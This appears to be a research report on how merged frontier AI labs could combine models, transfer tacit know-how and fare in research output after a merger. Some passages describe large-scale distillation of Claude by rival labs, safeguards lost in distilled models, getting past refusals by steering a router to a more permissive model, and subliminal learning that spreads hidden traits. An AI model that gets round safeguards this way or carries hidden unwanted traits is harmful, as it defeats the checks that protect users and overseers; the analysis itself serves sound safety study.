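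A merged lab can also leave the teacher on its own chips and training stack, because the teacher only has to send back a numerical grade for each token. At four bytes each, grades for 100 billion tokens take up 400 gigabytes. OpenAI's model could therefore learn from Gemini without anyone porting Gemini to GPUs.

How much it would learn is less certain. Most experiments use a teacher that is clearly better than the student, and even then the student may not catch up. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), students that learned from a teacher with 12 billion weights approached the quality of the comparison models but didn't consistently match it. The leading labs' models are much closer in strength, so a student would gain mainly where its teacher is ahead. Cohere found that having models write new coding problems and solutions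 helped its small models but did almost nothing for its larger ones, which needed human annotation and improved versions of existing examples. On-policy grading also can't correct a gap in the student's knowledge if the subject never comes up in its attempts.

### Different tokenizers and several teachers

The divergence compares two lists of probabilities, which works only if both lists refer to the same tokens. Rival labs' models use different sets of tokens. One model might represent "playing" as a single token and the other as "play" followed by "ing".

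The simplest way around this is to train the student on text the teacher has generated, retokenized with the student's own tokenizer. This works for any pair of models, but it discards the teacher's probabilities and rules out on-policy grading, in which the teacher scores the student's own output.

Another way is to compare the models over stretches of text where both models' tokens begin and end at the same letters. If the student splits "playing" into "play" and "ing" and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, it gives the whole word 0.4. If the teacher gives its single token for the word 0.3, the penalty is ln(0.4/0.3), about 0.29. This provides a training signal for each short stretch, but not for each token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists SimCT as one method that tries to recover more of the missing detail. FuseLLM instead tries to align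 the two vocabularies, which takes repeated queries to the source models and, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest, doesn't always work well.

A student model can also learn from several teachers. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as a core technique for finishing language models, and presents a simple way to use it for several tasks. The researchers label each example with its task and send the student's attempt to the teacher for that task. Xiaomi used several specialised teachers for its model MiMo-V2-Flash. The technique is now called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), and the growing literature on it includes *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026).

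A merged lab could do the same with one member's model as the student, for instance by sending coding attempts to Claude and questions about images to Gemini. But most of the teachers in the examples above come from the same base model as the student, so they share its tokenizer and much of its style. Teachers from rival labs would differ in tone, length and how much reasoning they show. If the lab sent similar requests to different teachers, the student would receive contradictory grades.

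### What Anthropic said about its rivals

Some companies evidently think a model's outputs alone are worth having. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using Claude to train their own models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The labs mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using tools. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude score answers against written criteria for use in reinforcement learning.

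If an average exchange had 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would be 32 billion tokens, or 0.16% of a pretraining run of 20 trillion. A merged lab could generate that many tokens within two days on 10,000 accelerators, even if the accelerators ran at a tenth of their training speed. It could also switch teacher models quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

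The accusation is weak evidence of how much capability the rivals gained from Claude's outputs. Anthropic claims that distillation can copy abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them, but it published no comparison of the rivals' models trained with and without those outputs. It also competes with these labs and cited the episode in arguing for export controls on chips. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in Fortune, placed it in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. The numbers do show that three labs found the outputs useful enough to collect on a large scale, which is consistent with the experiments.

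### Using the models as they are

The merged lab could also keep both models unchanged and send each request to whichever is likely to answer it best. Suppose that half of all requests are about code and half about law. Model A handles 80% of code requests and 60% of legal requests well, and model B handles 60% of code requests and 80% of legal requests well. Either model alone would handle 70% of all requests well. A router that always chose the stronger model for the subject would raise this to 80%, and one that did so nine times out of ten would raise it to 78%. The router can be a small model that only reads the request, so it adds little compute.

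Routing can't solve a problem that every available model fails. Switching models partway through a long conversation is also awkward, because the new model has to process the whole conversation from the start. Software that businesses have built around one model's behavior may stop working if another model answers, so most of these customers would probably want to keep the model they chose.

For tasks with an automatic test, the lab could instead run both models and keep whichever answer passes. If A solves 80% of coding tasks, B solves 60%, and their failures are independent, at least one succeeds 92% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same problems are hard for both models, and the lab would have to run both on every task. But this could be excellent for making training data, because the lab would need the extra compute only once, when it generates the data.

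Cohere used a similar method in its work on other languages, collecting answers from all of its specialised models, scoring them with a separate model, and training on the best ones. In human evaluations, the model-written answers were often as good as the human-written references or better. The same procedure would work for models with nothing in common, and the lab could add the results directly to the successor's training data, whatever stack it had chosen.

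Keeping separate models would cost no more than the labs already spend, but it would delay the savings from running a single product. The labs would also have to keep several safety teams and sets of tests.

### Whether safety training and hidden traits survive

Distillation may not copy the safety habits that a lab has trained into its model, such as refusing to help with weapons. Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". It gives no test results, but the claim is plausible because a student trained on millions of coding answers gets very few examples of refusals to learn from. If only one prompt in 100,000 would bring out a particular safety behaviour, a million random prompts would contain about ten examples of it. A merged lab would have the teacher's safety data, so it could prevent this by deliberately including the rare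 cases. It would also have to rebuild any protection that sits outside the weights, such as a separate program that blocks dangerous answers.

Averaging doesn't reliably preserve safety training either. Cohere trained one version of its model specifically for safety, but reported that polishing after the merge had the largest effect on how safely and helpfully the final model responded. To polish the model, Cohere trained it further on selected answers and human preferences, partly to repair faults introduced by merging.

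Routing leaves each model's safety training intact but may make the system as a whole less safe. If one lab's model refuses a request and another's doesn't, a user can rephrase it until the router picks the more permissive model. To prevent this, the merged lab would have to apply the stricter rule to both.

A student model may also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. In a 2025 study of this effect, which they called subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues told a language model to be obsessed with an animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the model on those numbers. The copy came to prefer the same animal, even though the data never mentioned it. When the animal was the owl, the share of answers naming it as a favourite rose from 12% to about 60%. Bad behaviour could pass through innocent-looking data in the same way.

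Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect when teacher and student had different base models. They also proved, for a simplified case, that if both began with the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a way of training that changes only a small set of added weights. The paper notes that Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in models trained through OpenAI's service, and that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

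Just after a merger, a hidden trait in one lab's model would be unlikely to reach another's through unrelated text, because OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models presumably have no common ancestor. Any trait that shows in the text could still transfer. The risk from hidden traits would return once the merged lab had a joint base model, since the shared starting point that allows teams to average their models' weights also allows hidden traits to spread. A lab that worked as Cohere does would therefore need to check each team's version for unwanted traits before merging it or training on its outputs.

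### Which option to choose

The table ranks the options for a merger of today's leading labs from best to worst. The delays are rough estimates, since no lab has published a timetable for this kind of work.

| Option | Extra compute | Delay | What the lab loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the models separate and route some requests | Very little | Days to weeks | The saving from running one model |
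| Have the models write and grade data for the successor | Less than 1% of a pretraining run per 100 billion tokens | None, if it happens while engineers prepare the successor | The teachers' probabilities, and any behaviour the prompts don't bring out |
| Distil the other models into one member's model | Less than 1% per 100 billion tokens, plus extensive testing | Weeks to months | Some of the teachers' skill, and possibly some of the student's own habits |
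| Transfer adapters between model families | Small in tests so far | Unknown, because nobody has tried it at this scale | About 7 points of F1 in Chen and colleagues' test, compared with direct training |
| Average the weights | Almost none | Until the labs share a base model | Nearly everything, if they try it with their present models |

The first two options go well together, and neither requires the labs to settle on a single stack first. The existing models could serve customers and produce training data while engineers spend months moving code and running trials, so the merged lab would still have competitive products even if the successor model arrived late.

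Distilling all the other models into one existing model is harder to justify. The lab would have to repeat its safety tests, persuade customers to switch and spend its researchers' time on a model it planned to replace. This would be worthwhile if the successor were a year away, or if the lab needed to free the chips that serve the other models. If the successor were due in four months, the lab would do better to save the teacher models' answers and use them to train the successor.

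## Historical and interview studies of know-how that is hard to write down

The models that a merged lab inherits could supply training data for a successor, but the staff would still need to know how to train that successor. Much of that know-how is in the heads of people who have worked on earlier large runs, and they would have to teach it to former rivals. Nobody seems to have published a study of such teaching between frontier labs. The closest evidence comes from sociologists and historians who interviewed physicists and weapons designers about skills that spread slowly. These interviews can reveal what the documents left out, but they are a poor guide to how often documents fall short, because sociologists find little to study in skills that spread easily.

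### Secret, unwritten and unwritable

According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge and observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi used the idea to argue that the state should not plan science, because only people who had done research could understand it well enough to manage it.

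The sociologist Harry Collins made the idea easier to apply. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on in person but have not put, or cannot put, into formulae, diagrams or instructions. The table lists his five kinds, with hypothetical examples from an AI lab.

| Kind | Why it stays unwritten | Possible example | How a merged lab could pass it on |
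|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The owner keeps it secret, or a report has no room for it | Experiments that failed | Open the records to both sides |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise that the learner lacks it | Which alarms engineers can ignore | Have each side watch the other work |
| Ostensive | Words can't convey it, but pointing can | What a dangerous loss curve looks like | Go through old runs together |
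| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't know that it matters | A quirk in an old data-cleaning script | Copy everything first and tidy up later |
| Uncognised | People can do it without knowing how | A sense of which ideas are worth testing | Long apprenticeship |

A common owner could open the labs' secret records on the first day. Knowledge that people never wrote down might take a few weeks of interviews to collect, and AI agents could probably recover some of it from old messages and code reviews. Skills that come only with practice would take longest to transfer, because the learner needs an expert and something to practise on.

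### Two instruments that were hard to copy

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful new gas laser. The device was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines how British laboratories learned to build one.

He asked each laboratory for the names of others and found seven that had built the laser or were trying to. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no more. He interviewed people at all seven and later at five North American laboratories.

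Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Two attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

One missing detail was the length of a wire. A circuit diagram shows the connection between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode only as a line, so people put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long lead to it. Collins explained in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that the long lead had too much inductance, a resistance to sudden changes in current, for the laser to work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to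 the electrode.

The experts didn't always know what mattered either. Researchers at one British laboratory thought they had to machine their laser's electrodes very precisely, which they couldn't do. Another laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Collins admits that his example was "untypically suitable" for making his point. The field was so new that few of its skills were part of a physicist's training, and even the laser's developers had contradictory theories of how it worked. Written instructions also improved. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, although the first laboratory to use it still telephoned the authors to check the tolerances.

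Collins's sapphire study gives a better idea of how long teaching takes. Physicists at Moscow State University had claimed for about 20 years that sapphire vibrates for a very long time after a tap, which makes it attractive for gravitational-wave detectors. Western laboratories could measure only about an eighth of the Russian figure. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. He returned to Glasgow in June 1999, and after another week the team got a reading at least twice as high as any previous one from outside Moscow.

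The Glasgow team had learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread, to spend half as long pumping out air before trial runs, and to grease the thread by running it behind an ear. They said the main lesson was patience. They used to accept a result after a morning of similar readings, while their visitor kept making tiny adjustments for days. One of the team then repeated the measurement at Stanford without the visitor.

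Three weeks of joint work, spread over a year, transferred a skill that 20 years of publications had not. But an Australian group reported succeeding independently at about the same time, which suggests that patient outsiders could also learn the skill on their own.

### Bombs built from somebody else's plans

Nuclear weapons development is closer to frontier AI in the number of people and specialities involved. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) combined the history of weapons programmes with designers' recollections. They concluded that if every designer died without training a successor, later designers would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

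In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. By 1945 Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study. Much of the unexpected work was practical, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles.

| Country | Time from start to first test | Help from an earlier programme |
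|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 years (1942–45) | None |
| Soviet Union | 4 years (1945–49) | A detailed description of the American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 5 years (1947–52) | A manual that Los Alamos veterans wrote from memory |
| France | 5 years (1955–60) | No known help with the design |
| China | About 9 years (1955–64) | Soviet training, and shredded but legible notes on implosion |

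Britain's experience is the most relevant to a merger. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew the bomb's parts and principle well, but none knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, and they filled the gaps with PVC tape. A lab that receives a few star researchers from a rival might likewise find that they understand the design but have never done some of the essential jobs.

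The dates can't show how long the missing know-how delayed each country, because the countries had different resources and had to produce their own plutonium or uranium as well as design a weapon.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had no such supply problem and could read everything that Los Alamos had written. But its first two tests, in 1953, failed, one so badly that it left the test tower standing. The laboratories were on bad terms, which made it hard to work together in person. Livermore had also deliberately tried a different kind of bomb, and new designs often fail, so the failures are only weak evidence that rival AI labs would struggle if they shared files without working together.

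The American nuclear weapon designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. But they said a new designer still took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". The designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, since the need for it was an argument against banning nuclear tests. However, the minority at the laboratories who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered.

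Some historical evidence also counts against a strong version of the argument. Every country's first nuclear test succeeded, as far as is known. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people who took short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources in the 1960s. They produced a design, but the exercise did not include building it.

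### Fogbank

An organisation can also lose its own know-how. In the 2000s the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed a classified material called Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. It had made the material in the 1980s and then closed the plant. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the NNSA for not dealing adequately with Fogbank, one of the programme's greatest risks.

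GAO found that the NNSA had kept few records of how to make Fogbank and that almost everyone who knew how had left. The nuclear warhead refurbishment was delayed by more than a year, according to Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed; government labs forgot how to make parts*, and the problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the cost.

The NNSA denied having lost the knowledge. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, it said that retirements had made rebuilding the plant harder but that it had since solved the problems. The Center itself blamed bad management rather than a lack of expertise. Both explanations could be right, because managers are responsible for keeping records and testing the process early.

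Better records, or interviews with the original workers before they retired, might still have missed the crucial fact. According to a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the modern process cleaned the raw material so well that it removed an impurity the original process had depended on. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered.

Anthropic's engineers had a similar surprise when they removed an old workaround and exposed the compiler bug it had been hiding. A merged lab could reduce the risk of such surprises by porting old code with all its oddities, checking that the copy trains equally good models, and only then removing the oddities one at a time.

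### What is hard to write down about a large training run

Engineers have to interpret problems while a training run is in progress. Google's 2022 report on its model PaLM describes about 20 sudden jumps in the loss during the largest run. The team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when the team used them from a different checkpoint, so the data alone was not the cause. This remedy is now public, but an engineer still has to judge whether a smaller fluctuation in the loss will pass or needs a costly restart.

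Experienced people can also misread a run. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of an April 2025 conversation among OpenAI staff, describes a rare fault in a PyTorch function that adds up numbers. The fault caused errors during GPT-4.5's training without stopping the run, and engineers needed a lot of debugging to find it. Staff recalled that when they voted on the most likely cause, the right answer got the fewest votes.

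Researchers also have to judge which results from small experiments will hold at full size. Suppose a change to the model lowers the loss by 0.030 in a run of 10²⁰ operations, by 0.022 at 10²¹ and by 0.014 at 10²². If the benefit keeps falling by 0.008 with every tenfold increase, the change will do slight harm at 10²⁴. If it instead shrinks by about a third each time, it will still be more than 0.006 at that size. Three points are too few to show which pattern is right, so researchers rely partly on how similar changes have turned out. A lab could write down much of this knowledge by recording every prediction next to the eventual result.

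Data mixtures involve the same kind of judgement. A file shows that a lab trained on 30% code, but it may not record that 40% looked better on smaller models. The people who ran those trials may remember why they chose 30% and which sources they tried and dropped.

A list of failed experiments is easier to share, but the reader needs to know how hard the researchers tried. Collins suggests that scientists report how many attempts a result took and how many it still takes. A merged lab could add the same facts to its experiment logs. A team deciding whether to retry an idea could then distinguish a failure after one afternoon from a failure after six weeks and 40 runs.

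These skills become less important once a lab has trained a model of a given size. In the same conversation, an OpenAI researcher estimated that five to ten people with OpenAI's current software and experience could retrain a model at GPT-4's level, whereas GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds. OpenAI still had to change its methods for a bigger model. According to Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that GPT-4.5 could not have run on exactly the same stack as GPT-4.

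Something similar happened in biology. Dennis writes that laboratories using the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first depended on one technician with "golden hands" and now buy a machine. For a merged lab, the hardest skills to transfer are therefore likely to be those needed for its next and largest training run.

### How newcomers have caught up

Tacit knowledge cannot be a very high barrier, because new companies have approached the frontier quickly. DeepSeek and xAI both started in 2023, and by early 2025 both had models that competed with the best American ones on many tests. xAI's founders included researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, who brought their experience with them. DeepSeek is stronger evidence, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody who worked on its V2 model had come back from overseas.

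DeepSeek could learn from published work and later published a good deal of its own. Its report on V3, the model that followed V2, describes the architecture, number formats and training schedule in detail, and says no jump in the loss forced a restart from an earlier checkpoint. But both newcomers needed about a year and a half to two years to catch up, well over twice the seven-month break-even delay for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Merging labs would start with far more experience than DeepSeek had, so they should need less time. Because the newcomers succeeded, a merger is unlikely to fail for lack of know-how, but it could still take too long.

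Merged labs would also have each other's code. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as anything that people can store and copy impersonally, and code clearly qualifies. A program can be copied exactly, without the small errors that can occur when people rebuild hardware, such as a wire that is too long. Code also contains thousands of small decisions that a paper leaves out, such as how far to limit an unusually large weight update, though often not the reasons for them.

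OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tested how well AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from the text alone, without using the authors' code. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes, which had 8,316 items in total. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who held or were working towards a PhD in machine learning scored 41% in 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%.

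Those scores date from early 2025, and agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, as the port of Bun shows. PaperBench is also closer to copying a rival from outside than to merging with one. An agent inside the merged lab could read and run the original code and ask questions of the people who wrote it.

### Teaching a former rival

The sapphire and laser cases suggest that the labs should mix their teams before the first joint frontier run, while one lab is still training a model on its own stack. Engineers from the other labs could take shifts on that run, predict what will happen after each warning sign and compare their predictions with the outcome. Smaller runs would give them more practice, but some problems appear only at full scale, and even rich labs do so few runs of that size that engineers who miss one could wait months for the next.

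The teams also need to stay together. Suppose five specialists each know something nobody else does, and each has a 20% chance of leaving within a year. If they decide independently, the lab has a 67% chance of losing at least one of those skills. If two people have each skill, that chance falls to 18%. In practice, colleagues who dislike a merger may leave together, and rivals such as Meta have been willing to pay heavily for such specialists.

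Pairs of specialists would not preserve all of a team's know-how. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their judgement was partly collective, because senior colleagues checked and argued over every proposal. According to a review by Taber, Collins went further in a 2010 book and located an important form of tacit knowledge in society rather than in individuals. A merged lab that spread a good training team across the organization might therefore lose know-how that no member could supply alone.

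Willingness to teach may be the hardest condition to meet. The laser builders told Collins that anybody could look around, but he found that some only answered questions and volunteered nothing. One said he always told the truth, but "not the whole truth". Even when Collins told laboratories which others were working on the laser, they made no new contacts. The most helpful British laboratory was a government one so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them.

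Researchers at merging labs would have more cause to fear for their jobs if managers planned to keep only one training team. They would have a reason to withhold the know-how that made them hard to replace, and nobody could easily tell if they did. Managers could reduce this fear by guaranteeing jobs before researchers start teaching their former rivals, and by rewarding them for what those rivals learn to do.

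Teaching also slows the teachers' own work, which is part of the reason for Brooks's law. One of the TEA laser's inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement to give talks and attend conferences. He told Collins that his development programme had stopped for the whole year.

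## Statistical studies of research output after technology mergers

Economists and management scholars have tried to use patents to measure how much research is usually lost in a merger, which a few well-documented cases can't show. They count the patents that inventors or companies file before and after a deal, and compare the change with what happened elsewhere. Some studies cover thousands of inventors, so one disastrous merger has little effect on the result. But most of the deals were in drugs, chemicals and electronics, and usually involved a large company buying a small one.

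### Why the comparison group matters

A patent lists its inventors, owner and filing date, so researchers can follow an inventor from company to company. Later patents cite the earlier ones they build on, and the number of citations a patent receives is a rough measure of the invention's importance.

Suppose inventors at acquired companies filed 2.0 patents a year before the sale and 1.5 after it, while similar inventors at independent companies went from 2.0 to 1.8 over the same years. Output fell by 0.5 at the acquired companies and by 0.2 at the independent ones, so the estimated effect of the sale is a loss of 0.3 patents a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sale. If the researchers had picked a comparison group that fell from 2.0 to 1.4, the sale would seem to have raised output by 0.1 patents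 a year.

Every available comparison group has some weakness.

| Comparison group | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Similar companies that made no deal | There are many of them | Companies often sell when they are already in trouble, so the merger looks too harmful |
| Companies that sold themselves later | They attracted buyers too | Their research may slow before their own sale, so the merger looks too harmless |
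| Companies whose deals collapsed | Both sides had wanted a deal | The collapse may itself do damage, so the merger looks too harmless |
| Rivals in the same market | They face the same conditions | The merger may change how much research they do |

*Technological Innovation and Acquisitions* (2009) shows how much the result depends on the comparison group. Companies that bid for others were less innovative than their peers, and had often been declining before the bid. Over the next three years, bidders that completed their deals did no worse than matching companies, while bidders whose deals failed did much worse. The acquisitions therefore look harmless when the completed bidders are compared with matching companies, and helpful when they are compared with the failed bidders.

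### Losses at the companies that were bought

*Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core* (Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick, 2006) studied 3,933 inventors at drug companies that had changed owners. Integration generally made the inventors less productive. Productivity fell most among those who had been important in their old company and lost the most status and centrality in the combined one. This is worrying for a merger of rival labs, since each has its own head of pretraining and the joint lab may need only one.

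*The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms* (Kapoor and Lim, 2007) also found that inventors at acquired companies became less productive than inventors at companies that had not been acquired. Kapoor and Lim attribute this to weaker incentives. The acquired inventors' output converged with that of the buyer's own inventors. They did better if the two companies had similar routines and moderately similar skills, and if the acquired company was large compared with the buyer.

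The most detailed figures come from biotechnology. In *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity*, Verginer, Parisi and colleagues (2022) followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions between 1990 and 2010 and compared them with inventors at companies that were acquired later. They reported that patents per inventor fell by 13.6% and citation-weighted patents by 35%, but these figures are differences in logarithms and correspond to falls of about 13% and 30%. The losses became clear within two years and levelled off after three, with no clear recovery within five.

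Departures explain only part of the fall in output. The share of inventors who had stopped filing patents for either company rose by 13.5 percentage points, but this measure treats scientists who stayed on as managers as departures. Output fell further among inventors who kept filing for the merged company than among those who went elsewhere.

But inventors whose patents shared at least four technical classes with the buyer's became more productive. Prolific inventors tend to work in more classes, so this may partly reflect that these inventors were already prolific. Still, the finding suggests that the damage to productivity depends on whether the buyer understands the work.

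Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, found larger losses with a different comparison. He used news reports to identify friendly mergers that had collapsed for reasons that seemed unrelated to the target's research, such as the 1987 stock market crash. Compared with these targets, companies that did merge saw their average citations per patent fall by about 60%. The typical inventor's impact fell by more than half. Inventors left at a similar rate whether or not the merger went through, so most of the loss came from people who stayed.

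The drop occurred only when the buyer was in a different line of business. Seru's explanation is that headquarters can't easily judge unusual research. If headquarters can move money between divisions, researchers have a reason to oversell their projects, and managers who know this avoid the most novel ones. Novelty fell more at buyers that already moved a lot of money between divisions.

Seru's 60% is a poor estimate for frontier labs because they are all in the same business and their managers can judge one another's work. The mechanism could still operate if the former labs remained separate groups and competed for a shared pool of chips. Some of the loss may be research that moved elsewhere. About 40% of the effect came from cases in which the buyer later entered a joint venture or alliance, and Seru found no difference in financial performance.

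Koh, Wang and You (2020) found a similar loss at the target companies, but also found that R&D productivity rose after the merger. The two findings are compatible because productivity here means output relative to spending. If a merger cuts inventions by 20% and research spending by 40%, inventions per dollar rise by a third. That might please shareholders, but it would be a failure for a project meant to reach superintelligence sooner.

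### When direct rivals merge

European drug mergers resemble a merger of frontier labs more closely because the companies had competed directly. In *How mergers affect innovation*, Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019) used a statistical model to match merged companies with others that had seemed about equally likely to merge. Patenting and research spending fell substantially after the mergers. They also fell by more than 20% within four years at competitors that had not merged, according to an article by two of the researchers, quoted in Fierce Pharma.

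One explanation is that companies often buy rivals with similar drugs in development. The merged company may then drop one of the two projects, and its remaining competitors have less reason to hurry. Haucap and colleagues show that economic models predict such a decline when companies were already doing a lot of research before the merger, as frontier labs are. But the decline at competitors might also have occurred because research in their field was becoming less promising, which could lead companies both to merge and to cut their budgets.

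Haucap and colleagues' result conflicts with Seru's finding that mergers within one line of business did no measurable harm. Seru studied the target companies' research across many industries and used failed deals for comparison, while Haucap and colleagues studied whole merged companies in one industry. Drug companies can also save a great deal by abandoning one of two similar clinical trials. It is therefore uncertain whether merging competitors slows research in general or mainly in industries like pharmaceuticals.

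Mergers might affect competitors differently in AI. If American labs merged to win a race, the developers left outside might work harder to catch up. If the purpose was control, a slowdown among outsiders like the one after drug mergers would be a welcome side effect.

### Evidence of gains

Ahuja and Katila (2001), in *Technological acquisitions and the innovation performance of acquiring firms*, measured the buyer's output instead of the target's. Their sample included 72 chemical companies that made 283 technology-related acquisitions between 1980 and 1991, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Shopping for R&D*. Buyers later produced more inventions when they acquired a larger stock of knowledge, measured by patents, but fewer when that stock was larger relative to their own. Moderately related knowledge helped most. A company learns little from one nearly identical to itself and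 has trouble using knowledge from a distant field.

This is compatible with Kapoor and Lim's finding that inventors do better when the acquired company is relatively large. A large acquired company can protect its own people and routines, but it disrupts more of the buyer's organisation.

Bena and Li (2014), in *Corporate Innovations and Mergers and Acquisitions*, analysed deals in many industries between 1984 and 2006. They compared completed mergers with bids that the buyer withdrew for reasons unrelated to innovation. When two companies had overlapping technology before a merger, the combined company produced significantly more patents afterwards. They measured overlap by how similar the companies' patents were, how much earlier work both cited, and how often they cited each other. Frontier labs would probably score highly on any comparable measure, since they use similar model designs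 and read the same papers.

Liu (2018) objects that company-wide totals are too crude. Google filed around 1,000 patents in the year before it announced its purchase of Motorola Mobility in 2011, many of them in fields unrelated to phones. A later rise in Google's total might therefore come from research that the merger did not affect.

A company's total patent output can also rise while the target's inventors file fewer patents. Suppose the buyer's inventors file 900 patents a year and the target's file 100. If the buyer's output rises by 5% and the target's falls by 30%, the total goes from 1,000 to 1,015. The studies of inventors and Bena and Li's study of companies could therefore both be right. In a merger of three equal labs, however, two-thirds of the researchers would come from outside the leading lab. If their output fell by 30% and the output of the leading lab's researchers rose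 by 5%, total output would fall by about 18%.

Some of the target's lost influence may reflect a change in what its inventors work on. *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries* (Bena, Erel and colleagues, 2021) compared the text of patents by the same inventors before and after mergers. The target inventors' patents became 28.9% to 46.8% more specific to the buyer's work, with no such change after failed mergers. Outsiders might cite these patents less even if they were more useful to the merged company.

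Other studies of high-technology deals have mixed results. Desyllas and Hughes (2009) examined 2,624 American acquisitions and found early setbacks, then more research spending relative to the companies' size, but no significant change in research productivity. Eminli, in *Essays on mergers and acquisitions and innovation*, found that merging companies produced more useful knowledge at a lower cost. Deals between a large and a small company led to the most patents and the most widely cited ones, so this result also favors an ordinary acquisition over a merger of equals.

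Creanza's study of the American Great Merger Wave, in which hundreds of industrial companies combined around 1900, reports the largest gains. It links patents, inventors and companies between 1880 and 1940. Among companies that already had patents, consolidation added 6 patents and 0.6 breakthroughs a year, increases of roughly four and six times. The gains came largely from companies setting up research laboratories after consolidating, where inventors were more productive. These mergers often joined many competitors, as a merger of AI labs would. But frontier labs already have large research departments, so a merger could not repeat the main source of the gain.

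### When integration helps and when it hurts

Full integration aligns the two companies' procedures, goals and authority, which makes it easier for the buyer to use what the newcomers know. It also takes away the newcomers' autonomy and disrupts their routines. Moreira calls these the coordination effect and the loss-of-autonomy effect.

Puranam, Singh and Zollo (2006), in *Organizing for innovation*, counted new products instead of patents. They compared small technology companies that the buyer absorbed with those it left as separate units. Absorption made a new product less likely immediately after the deal. It also harmed companies that had never launched a product. These effects disappeared as the companies' development work matured. Penn State's Smeal business school goes further in a summary of the study, saying that immediate integration slows innovation at first but improves it in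 the longer run, and advising against gradual integration.

In *What they know vs. what they do*, Puranam and Srikanth (2007) found that integrating the target helped buyers use its existing knowledge in their own inventions, but made them less able to rely on it for a continuing supply of new inventions. Buyers with more experience of acquisitions limited this disruption, but there was no evidence that they gained more from coordination.

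A merged AI lab would want both the labs' existing knowledge and continuing invention. The existing knowledge includes kernels, data filters, reinforcement learning environments and records of failed experiments, and the labs would get more from these if the same team could use and change them. New architectures and training methods depend more on continuing invention. It would make sense to combine the teams that maintain the stack and leave some exploratory research groups as they are, at least for a year or two.

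Groups left separate after a merger might still coordinate fairly well. Puranam and Singh (2009) argue in *Integrating Acquired Capabilities* that existing common ground can partly substitute for integration, with less disruption. AI researchers at different labs have a lot of common ground, including published methods, shared programming tools and former colleagues.

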